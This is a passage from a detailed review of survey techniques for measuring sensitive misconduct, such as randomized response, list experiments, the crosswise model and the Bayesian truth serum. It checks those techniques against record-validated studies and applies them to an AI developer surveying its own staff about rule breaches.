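Randomized response and list experiments work only if respondents believe that nobody can trace an answer to what they did, but the bogus pipeline requires them to believe the opposite. Respondents who are told both in the same questionnaire have good reason to doubt each claim.

Combining log checks with a forced-response survey also fails in practice. In the three-coin version, an innocent employee who tosses three heads must say yes. A researcher who checks the logs will find no breach, so the employee's answer will look false even though she followed the instructions. For a guilty employee, the logs weaken the coins' protection. If suspicious log entries already lead an observer to put the chance that an employee broke a rule at 50%, a yes raises it to 88%. For an employee with no such entries, a yes raises it from 10% to 44%.

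Using each method on a different half of the staff would help only if the halves didn't talk to each other, and in a company of 400 people they will talk.

A check on the survey's total, rather than on individual answers, would be easier to reconcile with anonymity. Fiedler and Schwarz (2015), in *Questionable Research Practices Revisited*, told German psychologists that they would test the survey's results with a "stochastic lie detector", a statistical method for diagnosing dishonest answers, and discard them if they looked biased. A developer could similarly announce that it would compare the survey's total with the number of breaches in its logs. This wouldn't expose anyone, so staff would have little personal reason to fear being caught lying. Fiedler and Schwarz gave the warning to their participants generally, so their survey can't show whether it made anyone more honest.

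### What a developer could tell its staff

An AI developer can use its existing usage logs instead of fake electrodes. Everybody there knows that the company records a good deal of what happens on its systems, so a claim that the researchers can check answers would be believable. The claim would be only partly true, because the logs don't cover personal phones and are poor evidence of why someone used AI.

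If the developer exaggerated by saying that it could verify every answer, the staff who built the logging systems would know that this was false. Unlike the students in Jones and Sigall's laboratory, other staff could then learn the truth from a single colleague's message in a company chat.

Psychologists have also argued since the 1970s over whether the bogus pipeline is ethical. According to Aguinis and Henle, critics object that researchers actively lie to people, press them to reveal private information and make it hard for them to withdraw freely. Defenders, including Sigall, replied that participants can still leave and that the method is no worse than other deceptions in psychology. Aguinis and Henle asked 180 undergraduates to read about one of six published experiments and judge it. On average, the students thought the benefits slightly outweighed the drawbacks (4.66 on a scale from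 1 to 7). But they expected people to be less willing to take part if told beforehand about the deception (3.29) or about a lie detector (2.91).

That is weak support for deceiving employees, because the students were judging a written summary of someone else's experience and no employer was involved. Consent means little if people would have refused had they known the truth, and employees find it harder than students to walk out. A 1988 US federal law bars most private employers from asking staff to take lie-detector tests, so a fake machine would be especially unwise. In the European Union, employers generally have to tell staff how they use personal data, and a false account of monitoring would be hard to reconcile with that duty. If the truth came out, staff would have reason to doubt the next survey and any promise of confidentiality on the company's reporting channels.

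The developer could instead link every answer to the logs and tell staff that it is doing so. Staff would then know what they were agreeing to, if the notice also explained what the logs don't cover. But their consent would still be doubtful, because refusing might look like an admission of guilt. European regulators are wary of relying on employees' consent for this reason. The people with most to hide would also be the most likely to refuse, so linking answers to the logs would not improve the survey much, even if everyone who took part answered honestly.

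Checking answers is ethically harder here than it was for voting. Hanmer and colleagues checked a public record of something legal, whereas researchers who match answers to a developer's logs may create new evidence that gets someone dismissed. They would have to keep the matched data from the employer, and they might not be able to if a court ordered them to hand it over.

Warning staff of a check against the logs is also least useful for breaches that the logs miss, where the survey is most needed. If the notice is honest, staff will know that the logs don't cover their personal phones, so the warning gives them no reason to admit to breaches there. Where the logs record breaches well, the developer could count the entries without a survey. The warning would help most with cases in between, such as an odd session with an unreleased model, where the log shows what happened but only the employee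 knows the purpose. Even then, the employee could admit to the session and lie about its purpose.

Hanmer and colleagues suggest a cheaper version for researchers who don't want to deceive anyone: checking a random sample of respondents. The notice to 400 employees might say that an outside researcher will compare the answers of 40 people, chosen at random, with specified company logs, and that the company will never see individual results. This is honest, exposes fewer people and treats everyone alike. If the researcher keeps the promise and publishes how the check went, the next survey could be more credible.

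A one-in-ten chance of a check may not deter anyone from lying. Suppose an employee rates the harm of being caught in a lie at 100. If the logs always reveal the breach, lying carries an average harm of 10, so honesty is the better choice only if admitting the breach would do less harm than that. If an admission could also lead to dismissal, lying is the better choice. The researcher therefore has to guarantee that an admission is safe while keeping some consequence for being caught in a lie. If the company learns who lied, the survey has become an investigation, but if it never does, the only consequence left is embarrassment in front of an outside researcher.

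The sample would also be too small to reveal how many people lie. If 10% of employees broke the rules, 40 checked employees would include about 4 rule-breakers. If the logs showed breaches by half of those 4, the researcher would have 2 people from whom to estimate the false negative rate.

### Paying for surprisingly common answers

A reward for honesty seems to require knowing who was honest. In 2004 the economist and psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed a way around this, the Bayesian truth serum. Respondents say what they did and also predict what percentage of the others will give each answer. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, give the score for an answer as

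score = log(share who gave the answer / geometric mean of the shares predicted for it)

The geometric mean is an average suited to ratios. For two numbers, it is the square root of their product. An answer scores above zero if it is more common than people predicted, and below zero if it is less common.

This rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own behaviour as evidence about everyone else's. Suppose 20% of a developer's staff have put confidential data into an unapproved tool. Those who did it predict that 30% of staff will say yes, while the others predict 10%. Each group also knows roughly what the other would predict.

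A rule-breaker who believes that 30% of staff broke the rule expects many colleagues to guess too low. If 30% of staff predict 30% and the rest predict 10%, the geometric mean of the predictions for "yes" is 13.9%. The rule-breaker therefore expects a yes to score log(0.30/0.139), or 0.77 with natural logarithms. Someone who kept the rule and believes that only 10% broke it expects the rule-breakers' guesses to raise the geometric mean to 11.2%. That person therefore expects a yes to score −0.11.

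| Respondent | Predicted share of yeses | Expected score for "yes" | Expected score for "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the rule | 30% | 0.77 | −0.18 |
| Did not break it | 10% | −0.11 | 0.03 |

Each person expects the true answer to score better. If everyone is honest, 20% say yes and the geometric mean of the predictions is 12.5%, so a yes actually scores 0.47 and a no scores −0.07. An innocent employee would have scored higher by lying, but could not have known that beforehand.

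The scoring rewards honesty only under certain conditions, most importantly that respondents expect one another to be honest. If most of the rule-breakers lied and only 8% of staff said yes, the same predictions would give a yes a score of −0.44, penalising the few who told the truth. Weaver and Prelec acknowledge that truth-telling is only one possible equilibrium, meaning a pattern of answers in which nobody expects to gain by changing only their own answer.

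The theory also assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs and updates them correctly from their own behaviour. If so, rule-breakers make higher predictions than other people, and everyone with the same behaviour makes the same prediction. Weaver and Prelec doubt that real respondents fit this assumption, since people with the same opinion make quite different predictions. At an AI developer, the assumption could fail badly for some breaches. An auditor who has never broken a rule may have seen dozens of cases, while an engineer who skipped one safety check may believe that nobody else ever has.

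Finally, the reward has to outweigh whatever people gain by lying. Weaver and Prelec asked 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognised. They had invented 24 of the items, so any claim to recognise those was false. Some participants were told that the third with the highest truth-serum scores would get $25 each, while the others were entered in a random draw for the same prize. The truth-serum group claimed to recognise fewer invented items, even when the researchers offered everyone an extra 10 cents for each item they said they recognised.

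This is better evidence than a rise in confessions would have been, because the researchers knew which items were fake and the truth serum reduced the number of yeses. The participants also took longer over the survey, so some of the improvement may have come from greater care. But 10 cents is a small incentive to lie, and a $25 bonus is unlikely to persuade someone to answer honestly if they think a yes could end their career.

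### Psychologists and their questionable practices

Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec used the truth serum in a survey of misconduct among academic psychologists, published in 2012. They emailed 5,964 psychologists at major American universities, and 2,155 (36%) responded. The survey asked whether they had ever engaged in each of ten questionable research practices, ranging from leaving results out of a paper to falsifying data.

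The survey was anonymous, so the researchers couldn't pay respondents for truthful answers. Instead, they promised to donate to a charity that each respondent chose. One group read that the donation would be larger the more truthful their answers were, as scored by an algorithm published in *Science*, and got a link to the article. The control group read only that there would be a donation. The scores did determine the donations, so nobody was deceived.

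| Practice | Admitted by control group | Admitted by truth-serum group |
|---|---|---|
| Not reporting all of a study's outcome measures | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Not reporting all of a study's conditions | 27.7% | 27.4% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as if predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Stopping data collection early after getting the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Claiming without good grounds that demographics don't affect the results | 3.0% | 4.5% |
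| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

The effect, measured as a ratio, tended to be larger for practices that respondents found harder to defend, which makes sense if people lie most about those practices. But falsification contributes a lot to this correlation. Of the ten differences, only those for early stopping and unexpected findings remained statistically significant after correcting for testing ten practices.

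The increase for falsification is the most interesting one for an AI developer, because falsifying data is the practice most likely to end a career. It is also among the least certain, since chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time. A developer with 400 staff could put only 200 in each group. At the same rates, about one person in the control group and three in the other would admit to falsifying data, which would be almost no evidence of a real difference.

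The truth-serum group also read a stronger request to be truthful, so the survey can't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of that request. The researchers also assumed that higher figures were more accurate. That is plausible for falsifying data, since few scientists would admit to it if they hadn't done it, but less plausible for practices that can be innocent.

### What the critics objected to

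Fiedler and Schwarz object that people who had done nothing wrong could truthfully answer yes to several of the questions. A psychologist might admit to "failing to report all of a study's dependent measures" (the outcomes that a study records) because no journal would print every check they had run. The most careful researchers might have the most unreported checks. Fiedler and Schwarz added "that are relevant for a finding" to this question and tightened the wording of several others. A developer's survey would need the same care, because an engineer whose tool didn't need approval could truthfully answer yes to "Have you used an AI tool without approval?"

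Their other main objection is to the word "prevalence". The 2012 survey counted psychologists who had *ever* done something, which is a poor guide to how often it happens. If 60% of researchers have at some point left out a measure, and they did so in 10% of their studies, the practice affects only 6% of studies. Fiedler and Schwarz asked 1,138 members of the German Psychological Association whether they had used each practice and, if so, in what percentage of their published findings. They multiplied the share of respondents who had used a practice by how often those respondents used it, and got far lower figures than the 2012 survey's.

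This doesn't show that the earlier admissions were false, since a share of people and a share of findings are different quantities. The German survey also changed the wording and the country, so it is hard to tell how much each mattered. When Agnoli and colleagues later put the original questions to Italian psychologists, 47.9% said they had left out outcome measures, a lower share than in the American survey.

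The criticism is stronger against another part of the 2012 survey. Its respondents also guessed how many colleagues had used each practice and how many of those would admit it. John, Loewenstein and Prelec combined these guesses with the admissions in the truth-serum group, which raised the figure for falsifying data from an admission rate of 1.7% to an estimate of 9%. The increase came entirely from respondents' beliefs about one another. Fiedler and Schwarz asked 35 graduate students in the Netherlands to estimate the share of all hypothesis tests affected by each practice, which should be much lower than the share of researchers who had ever used it. The students gave nearly the same figures as the American survey had found for researchers. Apparently they were reporting a general impression of how common each practice was, regardless of the question.

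A developer's survey could avoid much of this dispute, and perhaps get more honest answers, by asking how many times each person did a specific thing in the past twelve months. In a smaller survey of 133 people at a research conference, John and colleagues gave half of them a choice of "never", "once or twice", "occasionally" and "frequently" instead of a plain yes or no. Those people admitted to an average of 6.0 out of 25 practices, compared with 3.8 for the others. Presumably, some people given the yes-or-no choice answered no about things they had done once or twice. One or two uses of an unapproved coding tool may not matter much, but running a dangerous model without its safeguards even once could cause harm.

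## Do the methods recover the truth where it is known?

To find out which method is most accurate, researchers need to know what respondents actually did. They have had this information for only a few kinds of behaviour, including benefit fraud, not voting, cheating for a small bonus and failing to comply with business tax rules.

### What each kind of test can detect

Höglinger and Jann distinguish three ways of testing a method. In a comparative study, researchers randomly divide a sample into groups and ask each about the same behaviour by a different method. They then favour the method that yields the most admissions, on the "more-is-better" assumption that a higher estimate is more accurate. In an aggregate-level study, they compare each estimate with the known total for the group, such as the official turnout at an election. In individual-level validation, they compare each respondent's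 answer with a record of what that person did.

An unreliable method can still produce the correct total, because its false negatives and false positives can cancel out. This happened among the hundred imaginary employees, when the survey missed 60% of the rule-breakers and wrongly counted 15% of the others. If a developer used the same method to measure a breach that only 2% of staff had committed, the estimate would be 15.5%. How far the errors cancel depends on how common the behaviour is, so researchers have to measure the two error rates separately.

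Researchers can check answers to a direct question by comparing each one with the record. Randomized response and list experiments hide individual answers, so nobody can tell whether a particular respondent lied. Researchers check these methods with partition validation, which uses the records to split respondents into people who did the thing and people who didn't, then estimates prevalence in each group separately. A perfect method would give estimates of 100% and 0%, apart from chance. The shortfall from 100% is the false negative rate, and the excess over 0% is the false positive rate.

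Suppose complete records show that 40 of the same 400 employees broke the rule, and all 400 answer by forced response with three coins. About 35 of the 40 would say yes if they were all honest, and about 5 would if they all lied whenever they were supposed to answer truthfully. If 20 say yes, the usual formula estimates that (0.50 − 0.125)/0.75 = 50% of them broke the rule. All of them did, so the false negative rate is 50%. Among the other 360, honest answers would produce about 45 yeses. If 54 say yes, the formula gives (0.15 − 0.125)/0.75, a false positive rate of about 3%. The researcher learns both rates without learning who lied. For a list experiment, the researcher would compare answers to the short and long lists within each of the two groups.

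The parts can be very small. With 40 rule-breakers, the standard error on that 50% is more than 10 percentage points. Partition validation therefore needs a large sample or a common behaviour.

Researchers often summarize the result as a correct classification rate, the share of respondents whom a method puts in the right group. In the example the rate is 92%, only two percentage points higher than if the survey had counted everyone as innocent.

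### A meta-analysis in favour of randomized response

*Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research* (Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and colleagues, 2004) reviewed 35 years of studies and concluded that randomized response gives more valid answers than conventional methods. It analysed 6 studies with individual records separately from 32 comparative studies.

In the six record-checked studies, an average of 38% of answers were wrong under randomized response, compared with 49% under other methods. The 49% appears to be a plain average of four methods: face-to-face interviews (42%), telephone interviews (46%), written questionnaires (47%) and computer interviews (62%). Each of the last three figures comes from a single study, while the face-to-face figure comes from five. Randomized response has only a 4-point advantage over face-to-face interviews, having done better in three of the five studies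 and worse in two. In one of those two, by Kulka and colleagues (1981), 28% of answers were wrong under randomized response and 16% in face-to-face interviews.

These 6 studies measured only false negatives, so they give no idea how many innocent people randomized response might have counted as guilty.

The 32 comparative studies look more favourable. On 168 of 226 questions, randomized response gave the result researchers would expect from more honest answers. On average, the difference was equivalent to raising an estimate from 10% to about 16%, and it grew with the sensitivity of the topic. Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues take this as a sign that the method helps most when people have most to hide.

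That is a reasonable reading, but careless answers could produce a similar pattern. As with lists, a person who answers at random in a symmetrical design, such as the three coins, counts on average as half a rule-breaker. If one respondent in ten did this, an estimate of 30% would rise only to 32%, while an estimate of 2% would rise to about 7%. The most sensitive behaviour is often the rarest, so carelessness would distort estimates of it most.

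### Respondents who had all done it

The best evidence in favour of randomized response is *A Comparison of Randomized Response* (van der Heijden, van Gils and colleagues, 2000), one of the 6 record-checked studies. The researchers interviewed people in the Netherlands about social security fraud. The interviewers didn't know it, but every respondent was already on record as having committed this fraud, so any denial was false.

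Of the 99 people asked directly, face to face, 25% admitted the fraud, compared with 19% of the 47 who answered on a computer. The estimate was 43% for the 96 people who used Kuk's two packs of cards and 49% for the 105 who used forced response. These two estimates are 18 and 24 points higher than the face-to-face result, and chance is unlikely to explain gaps that large.

Careless answering probably doesn't explain the result either. If 25% of attentive respondents would admit fraud, nearly all respondents would have had to answer at random to raise the estimate to 49% in a symmetrical design. Randomization probably persuaded some people to tell the truth, but about half still concealed their fraud.

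However, these people had already been caught, unlike an engineer whose breach nobody has noticed. They may have had less to lose by admitting fraud than someone who had got away with it, or they may have suspected that the researchers knew.

Wolter and Preisendörfer (2013) later found almost no benefit from randomized response when they questioned people convicted of crimes. According to Bursztyn and colleagues, 58% of the 219 people asked directly admitted a conviction, while the estimate from randomized response was 60%, based on 332 people. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −9 to 13 points, so a modest benefit is possible, but one as large as in the Dutch experiment is unlikely. Kirchner (2015) found much the same with people who had received unemployment benefits. When asked directly, 87% said they had received them, and the estimate from randomized response was 85%.

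One possible reason, which Höglinger and Jann also discuss, is that randomization makes it safer to lie as well as to tell the truth. A person who would have felt obliged to answer a direct question truthfully can deny a conviction when coin flips disguise the answer, and nobody can show that they lied.

Everyone in these three studies had done the thing in question, so none of the studies could reveal false positives, where a method counts an innocent person as guilty. In such a sample, a guilty person who answers at random also makes the method look better. At a developer where perhaps 5% or 10% of staff had broken a rule, most respondents would be innocent, so false positives would matter a great deal.

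### Dice games with a chance to cheat

Höglinger and Jann designed their study to detect both errors. In late 2013 they recruited 6,505 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and analysed the answers of 6,152. Participants earned $1 for a survey and could win another $2 in one of two dice games.

In the prediction game, participants silently predicted the result of a die roll, clicked to roll the die and reported whether they had been right. Nobody else knew their prediction, so they could cheat safely. By chance, one in six (about 17%) should predict correctly. About 42% claimed they had, so about 25% of participants must have lied. In the roll-a-six game, participants won by rolling a six on the survey page. The software recorded the roll, which they could easily have guessed, and only about 5% cheated.

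Later in the survey, the researchers asked everyone whether they had reported their result honestly. They randomly assigned each person to one of four methods, which were a direct question, forced response, an unrelated question and the crosswise model.

Partition validation was straightforward for the roll-a-six game because the researchers knew who had cheated. For the prediction game, they had to estimate how often cheats and honest players admitted to cheating. People who said they had lost were presumably honest, so any "admission" among them was a false positive. People who said they had won included both cheats and lucky guessers, and the lucky guessers were known to be one-sixth of all players. The researchers assumed that lucky guessers made false admissions at the same rate as losers, subtracted these from the winners' admissions, and attributed the rest to the cheats.

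A researcher who assumed that higher estimates are more accurate would have picked the crosswise model, because it gave the highest estimate for four of the five behaviours in the survey, which also covered shoplifting, tax evasion and not voting. In the prediction game, its estimate was also the closest to the truth, at 15% when 27% of that group had cheated. The other methods gave 4% or less.

But the crosswise model counted 28% of the actual cheats as cheats, along with 11% of the honest players. Since there were far more honest players, about half of the 15% it counted as cheats were innocent. In the roll-a-six game, where false positives were similarly common but cheating was rare, it estimated that 14% of players had cheated when 6% had, and nearly four-fifths of the apparent cheats were innocent.

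Forced response and the unrelated question method mostly avoided false positives, but they didn't make cheats significantly more honest. Forced response gave an estimate of −2% for the roll-a-six game, probably because some people refused to give a forced yes.

When asked directly, only about 10% of cheaters in the prediction game admitted cheating, compared with about 71% in the roll-a-six game. This fits the idea that people are more honest when they think someone could check.

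Höglinger and Jann conclude that no indirect method beat the direct question. That is clearly true of the roll-a-six game. In the prediction game, whether the crosswise model did better depends on the measure. It classified fewer people correctly than the direct question (73% against 79%), but it separated cheats from honest players somewhat better. It counted 28% of cheats and 11% of honest players as cheats, while the direct question counted 10% and almost none. The extra admissions from cheats were real, but using them would require a known false positive rate.

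Participants in this study risked little beyond $2 and some embarrassment. Mechanical Turk participants may also have been less attentive than professionals answering about their own workplace.

### An election total that came out right

Kuhn and Vivyan (2022) applied partition validation to list experiments on voting, using official records from the 2017 elections in the United Kingdom and New Zealand. The disapproved behaviour in these experiments was failing to vote.

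In the British survey, 13% of respondents had not voted. On the total alone, the list did better, with an estimate of 14% against the direct question's 10%. But Bursztyn and colleagues report higher error rates for the list among both voters and non-voters. The direct question missed 27% of the non-voters and wrongly counted 2% of the voters as non-voters, while the list missed 43% and wrongly counted 8%. Because voters were so numerous, the 8% wrongly counted made up for the non-voters the list missed, and about half of the people in its estimate had voted.

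In New Zealand, where 6% had not voted, the errors did not cancel out. The direct question gave an estimate of 4% and the list gave 10%. About two-thirds of the list's estimate came from people who had voted. The list did worse than the direct question on both kinds of error in both countries.

This is a hard test for the list, because people are already fairly honest about voting. The test does not show whether the list would do better on something people hide more often.

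### Ugandan firms and their tax records

Markhof, Dietrich and Vincent (2025), in *Lies in disguise*, compared the direct question, the list experiment, randomized response and the Bayesian truth serum on the same kind of respondent. They worked with Uganda's national tax authority and Kampala's municipal tax authority, and linked their registers by taxpayer number. The linked records showed whether and when more than 138,000 firms had filed or paid.

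The researchers then interviewed 3,383 small and medium-sized businesses, 1,460 in late 2023 and 1,923 a year later. They did the second round to see whether the results would hold up and to study what caused the errors. In 87% of cases they spoke to the person who knew most about the firm's taxes. Interviewers read out a standard explanation of the rules to reduce errors caused by not knowing them.

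According to its study registration, *Validating measurement approaches for sensitive topics with administrative tax data in Uganda* (Dietrich, Markhof and Vincent, 2023) measured whether firms met the filing requirements for the national business tax and the requirements for a municipal trade licence. Failing to meet these requirements is a more mundane offence than "tax evasion" suggests, and a non-compliant firm is more like an engineer who skipped a required approval than a fraudster hiding income.

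The records showed that 43% of firms had not complied. Bursztyn and colleagues give the estimates and error rates for an earlier draft of the study, with sample sizes that match the study's first wave. The table shows these as counts per 100 firms, of which 43 had broken the rules and 57 had not. The two counts for the truth serum are approximate because they are calculated from its estimate and its share of correct classifications.

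| Method | Estimate (95% interval) | Non-compliant firms counted, of 43 | Compliant firms counted, of 57 | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 9% (7 to 11) | 6 | 3 | 60% |
| Truth serum | 10% (8 to 12) | 5 or 6 | 4 or 5 | 58% |
| List experiment | 20% (16 to 24) | 11 | 9 | 59% |
| Randomized response | 30% (24 to 36) | 15 | 15 | 57% |

The estimates range from 9% to 30%, yet the methods hardly differ in how many firms they classify correctly. Without the tax records, a researcher would have seen that randomized response gave three times the estimate of the direct question and concluded that it had overcome the firms' reluctance. It did get 15 non-compliant firms to admit it, compared with 6 for the direct question, but it also wrongly counted 12 more compliant firms as non-compliant. About six in ten of the additional firms it counted were therefore compliant,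 and the same is true of the list method.

None of the methods classified firms much better than a guess. Randomized response was right 57% of the time, exactly as often as assuming that every firm had complied.

The confidence intervals were misleading too. None of the four includes the true 43%, and the interval for the direct question doesn't overlap with those for the list and randomized response methods. An ordinary interval reflects only the uncertainty within one method. Markhof and colleagues found that the differences between methods were about ten times as large as the standard errors, and that standard quality checks on such data did not reliably reveal the problem.

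#### Two meanings of "false positive rate"

In a footnote, Bursztyn and colleagues define the 5% false positive rate for the direct question as a share of the firms reporting evasion. In their appendix, they use the usual definition, a share of the compliant firms.

Only the ordinary definition fits the other figures. If 15% of the 43 non-compliant firms and 5% of the 57 compliant ones report an offence, the estimate is 6.5 + 2.9 = 9.3%, which matches the published 9%. The same check works for the list and for randomized response, with false positive rates of 16% and 27%. (The review's text gives 18% for the list, but 16% fits better.)

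The choice of definition affects how far a yes can be trusted. On the footnote's definition, 95% of the firms that admitted an offence when asked directly had committed one, compared with about 69% on the ordinary definition. The ordinary definition gives about 54% for the list and just under half for randomized response. The earlier illustration with 200 firms used the footnote's definition, so it made admissions look more reliable than they were.

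#### How good were the tax records?

A register can also be wrong, for example if a firm's payment never reached the database. Or a firm's owner might sincerely but wrongly believe that an accountant had filed. In either case, researchers would count an honest answer as a lie. Markhof and colleagues tested respondents' knowledge of the tax rules and say that their results held up, which makes honest confusion about the rules a less likely explanation for mismatches between the survey and the register.

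Validation can also mislead when the records are incomplete. Dietrich, Markhof and Vincent (2026) report in a companion paper, *The cost of bureaucratic fragmentation*, that linking the two authorities' records almost tripled the detectable non-compliance. Only 14% of verifiably active firms complied with both authorities. If the researchers had validated their survey against only one authority's files, they might have mistaken many truthful admissions for false positives. A developer that checked a survey against the logs of a single system would run the same risk.

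### Academics, but no records

*Handle with Care* (Jerke, Johann and colleagues, 2020) tested the list experiment and the crosswise model on people much more like AI researchers. The Zürich Survey of Academics reached 15,972 scholars at 236 universities in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, with a response rate of about 11%. It asked whether they had ever submitted the same results to two or more journals without saying so, and whether they had intentionally manipulated data to confirm a research question. About 95% said they would feel uncomfortable admitting to manipulation, and about two-thirds said the same about duplicate submission.

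The researchers randomly assigned people to a direct question, a short list, a long list or the crosswise model. They excluded people who had never published from the results on duplicate submission, and people with no experience of data analysis from the results on manipulation.

| Method | Submitted the same results twice (standard error) | Manipulated data (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 3.0% (0.3) | 1.5% (0.3) |
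| List experiment | 2.2% (1.7) | −3.3% (2.0) |
| Crosswise model | −7.1% (2.5) | 9.0% (2.5) |

No records exist to check these answers against, but a share of people can't be negative, so both estimates must be wrong. The list estimate of −3.3% might be due to chance if the true figure is near zero. Chance is a less plausible explanation for the crosswise model's estimate of −7.1%, which is almost three standard errors below zero.

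The harmless statement may be the cause. Academics in earlier interviews had become suspicious of the usual questions about birthdays, so Jerke and colleagues instead used a statement about having attended more than four conferences in the past twelve months. From another part of the sample, they estimated that about a third of respondents had done so. The crosswise formula magnifies any error in that share. If the share in the crosswise group had been 31% instead of 33%, the formula would have produced an estimate of about −7% for a true prevalence of zero. Respondents who picked "same" because it felt safer would also have lowered the estimate.

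Jerke and colleagues are rightly wary of the crosswise model's 9.0% estimate for data manipulation, which is six times the estimate from direct questioning. It would count as a success on the assumption that higher estimates are more accurate, but in the dice games the model wrongly counted 11% or 12% of honest players as cheats. A false positive rate of that size would produce an estimate above 9% even if no academic had manipulated data.

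Jerke and colleagues advise researchers to avoid both methods or at least use them with care. They suspect that some misconduct may be too sensitive for any survey question. Their respondents were extremely well educated, so their results also suggest that surveying a clever workforce is unlikely to solve the problem.

### The results side by side

The next table shows the main results. "Missed" is the false negative rate and "wrongly counted" is the false positive rate. A dash means the study could not measure the error. Negative rates can arise by chance or when respondents don't follow the instructions.

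| Behaviour | Method | Truth | Estimate | Missed | Wrongly counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit fraud, Netherlands | Direct, face to face | 100% | 25% | 75% | – |
| | Direct, computer | 100% | 19% | 81% | – |
| | Kuk's cards | 100% | 43% | 57% | – |
| | Forced response | 100% | 49% | 51% | – |
| Criminal conviction | Direct | 100% | 58% | 42% | – |
| | Randomized response | 100% | 60% | 40% | – |
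| Cheating, prediction game | Direct | 24% | 2% | 90% | 0% |
| | Forced response | 27% | 1% | 91% | −2% |
| | Unrelated question | 26% | 4% | 85% | 0% |
| | Crosswise model | 27% | 15% | 72% | 11% |
| Cheating, roll-a-six game | Direct | 4% | 4% | 29% | 1% |
| | Forced response | 5% | −2% | 59% | −4% |
| | Unrelated question | 5% | 5% | 45% | 3% |
| | Crosswise model | 6% | 14% | 47% | 12% |
| Not voting, United Kingdom | Direct | 13% | 10% | 27% | 2% |
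| | List | 13% | 14% | 43% | 8% |
| Not voting, New Zealand | Direct | 6% | 4% | 29% | 0% |
| | List | 6% | 10% | 39% | 8% |
| Tax non-compliance, Uganda | Direct | 43% | 9% | 85% | 5% |
| | Truth serum | 43% | 10% | About 87% | About 8% |
| | List | 43% | 20% | 75% | 16% |
| | Randomized response | 43% | 30% | 65% | 27% |
| Data manipulation by academics | Direct | Unknown | 1.5% | – | – |
| | List | Unknown | −3.3% | – | – |
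| | Crosswise model | Unknown | 9.0% | – | – |

The academics most resemble a developer's staff as people, but their survey had no records to check answers against, so it can't show which method was right. Among the studies with records, the Ugandan one is the closest match. Its respondents either had or hadn't met a formal requirement, and the authority that could punish a breach kept files that they knew about. The dice players had much less at stake, and the Dutch respondents had already been caught.

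Conditions at an AI developer would still differ greatly from those in Uganda. A business owner in Kampala is accountable to a tax office, while an engineer is accountable to an employer, who may own the laptop used for the survey. Interviewers questioned the Ugandan firms, whereas a developer would probably use a web form. Its staff are used to probability and might make fewer mistakes with coins or lists, though the academics' results give reason to doubt this. The rate of serious breaches at a developer is also probably far below 43%.

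False positives would matter more if few staff had broken the rule. If the Ugandan error rates applied to a developer where 10% of staff had broken a rule, the direct question would give an average estimate of 6%, the list 17% and randomized response 28%. If the number of rule-breakers then doubled, each estimate would rise by only about one percentage point, so the developer would be unlikely to notice the increase.

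## Why do the methods fail, and can the errors be corrected?

In the dice games and in Uganda, the methods missed many of the guilty and also counted some of the innocent as guilty. Two causes probably explain much of this. People who distrust the device ignore its instructions, which mostly makes estimates too low. People who misunderstand the device, or don't make the effort to use it properly, answer more or less at random, which makes estimates of rare behaviour too high.

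### Refusing to say yes

Forced response requires some innocent people to say yes. *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2018) reports nine experiments on randomized response. Respondents worried that researchers would mistake an innocuous answer for an admission. In most of the experiments, randomized response gave lower estimates than a direct question, and in several it gave negative estimates.

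The three-coin survey of 400 employees shows how an estimate can fall below zero. Suppose that nobody has broken the rule. About 50 people toss three heads and should say yes, but 20 of them refuse. That leaves 30 yeses, or 7.5%, and the formula gives (0.075 − 0.125)/0.75 = −6.7%. In general, if a share d of the people who toss three heads refuse to say yes,

estimate = prevalence − d × q/p

With three coins, q/p is 1/6, so refusal by 40% always lowers the estimate by 6.7 percentage points. If the true prevalence were 10%, the estimate would be 3.3%, even if every rule-breaker who had to answer truthfully did so. A direct question would give a closer estimate, 5%, if half the rule-breakers denied breaking the rules. Researchers would recognize a negative estimate as an error, but they might not notice this one because 3.3% is plausible.

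The problem disappeared when the behaviour was desirable, and even when John and colleagues merely described it as desirable. This supports their explanation, since people are unlikely to mind being falsely recorded as having done something good. It is also evidence against blaming the problem on respondents' arithmetic errors, which would presumably also occur when the behaviour was desirable.

A simple modification reduced the problem by addressing innocent respondents' fear that a "Yes" would look like a confession, and it helped most when that fear was strong. A developer could try something similar by changing the answer "Yes" to "Yes, or I tossed three heads", so that innocent employees could choose it without seeming to confess. This wouldn't help an employee who thinks the company is recording the coin tosses.

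Coutts and Jann (2011) also found, in an online study, that respondents had limited trust in randomized response. *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research* (Höglinger and Diekmann, 2017) lists this study among the technique's disappointing applications. A strong bias towards false "no" answers made the estimates unreliable, especially for the more sensitive questions. The item count technique did better on every measure Coutts and Jann used, perhaps because it never requires an innocent person to say yes to the sensitive question.

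### Why one person's honesty depends on everyone else's

Even a respondent who fully understands the device may have a good reason to disobey it. *Eliciting Private Information with Noise* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2013) models Warner's design as a game in which respondents weigh their dislike of lying against their dislike of being suspected.

The basic argument for randomized response is that it reduces how much suspicion people can avoid by lying. If 10% of staff have committed a breach and everyone answers honestly using Warner's spinner with p = 3/4, a yes raises the suspicion that a person broke the rule to 25%, and a no lowers it to about 4%. Someone whose honest answer is yes can therefore avoid 21 points of suspicion by lying. With a direct question that everyone else answered honestly, a rule-breaker could avoid 100 points. An employee who would accept 50 points of suspicion rather than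 lie would therefore be honest with the spinner but not with the direct question.

Suppose instead that the same employee expects all their colleagues to say no, whatever the spinner shows. A no then leaves the suspicion at 10%, while a lone yes looks like a confession and might raise it close to 100%. The employee lies, because lying avoids a rise of about 90 percentage points. Both patterns are equilibria, because in each one nobody gains by changing only their own answer. The spinner is the same in both, so the outcome depends on what staff expect of one another, which a researcher can do little to control.

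Blume and colleagues also tested their model in a laboratory, using money to make participants averse to lying and to being identified as the stigmatized type. As the model predicted, randomization made the stigmatized participants tell the truth more often, but they still lied often. Contrary to the prediction, the randomized answers as a whole were less informative than direct ones. Small payments are a poor substitute for the fear of dismissal, so the experiment is better evidence about the logic of the method than about how often engineers would lie.

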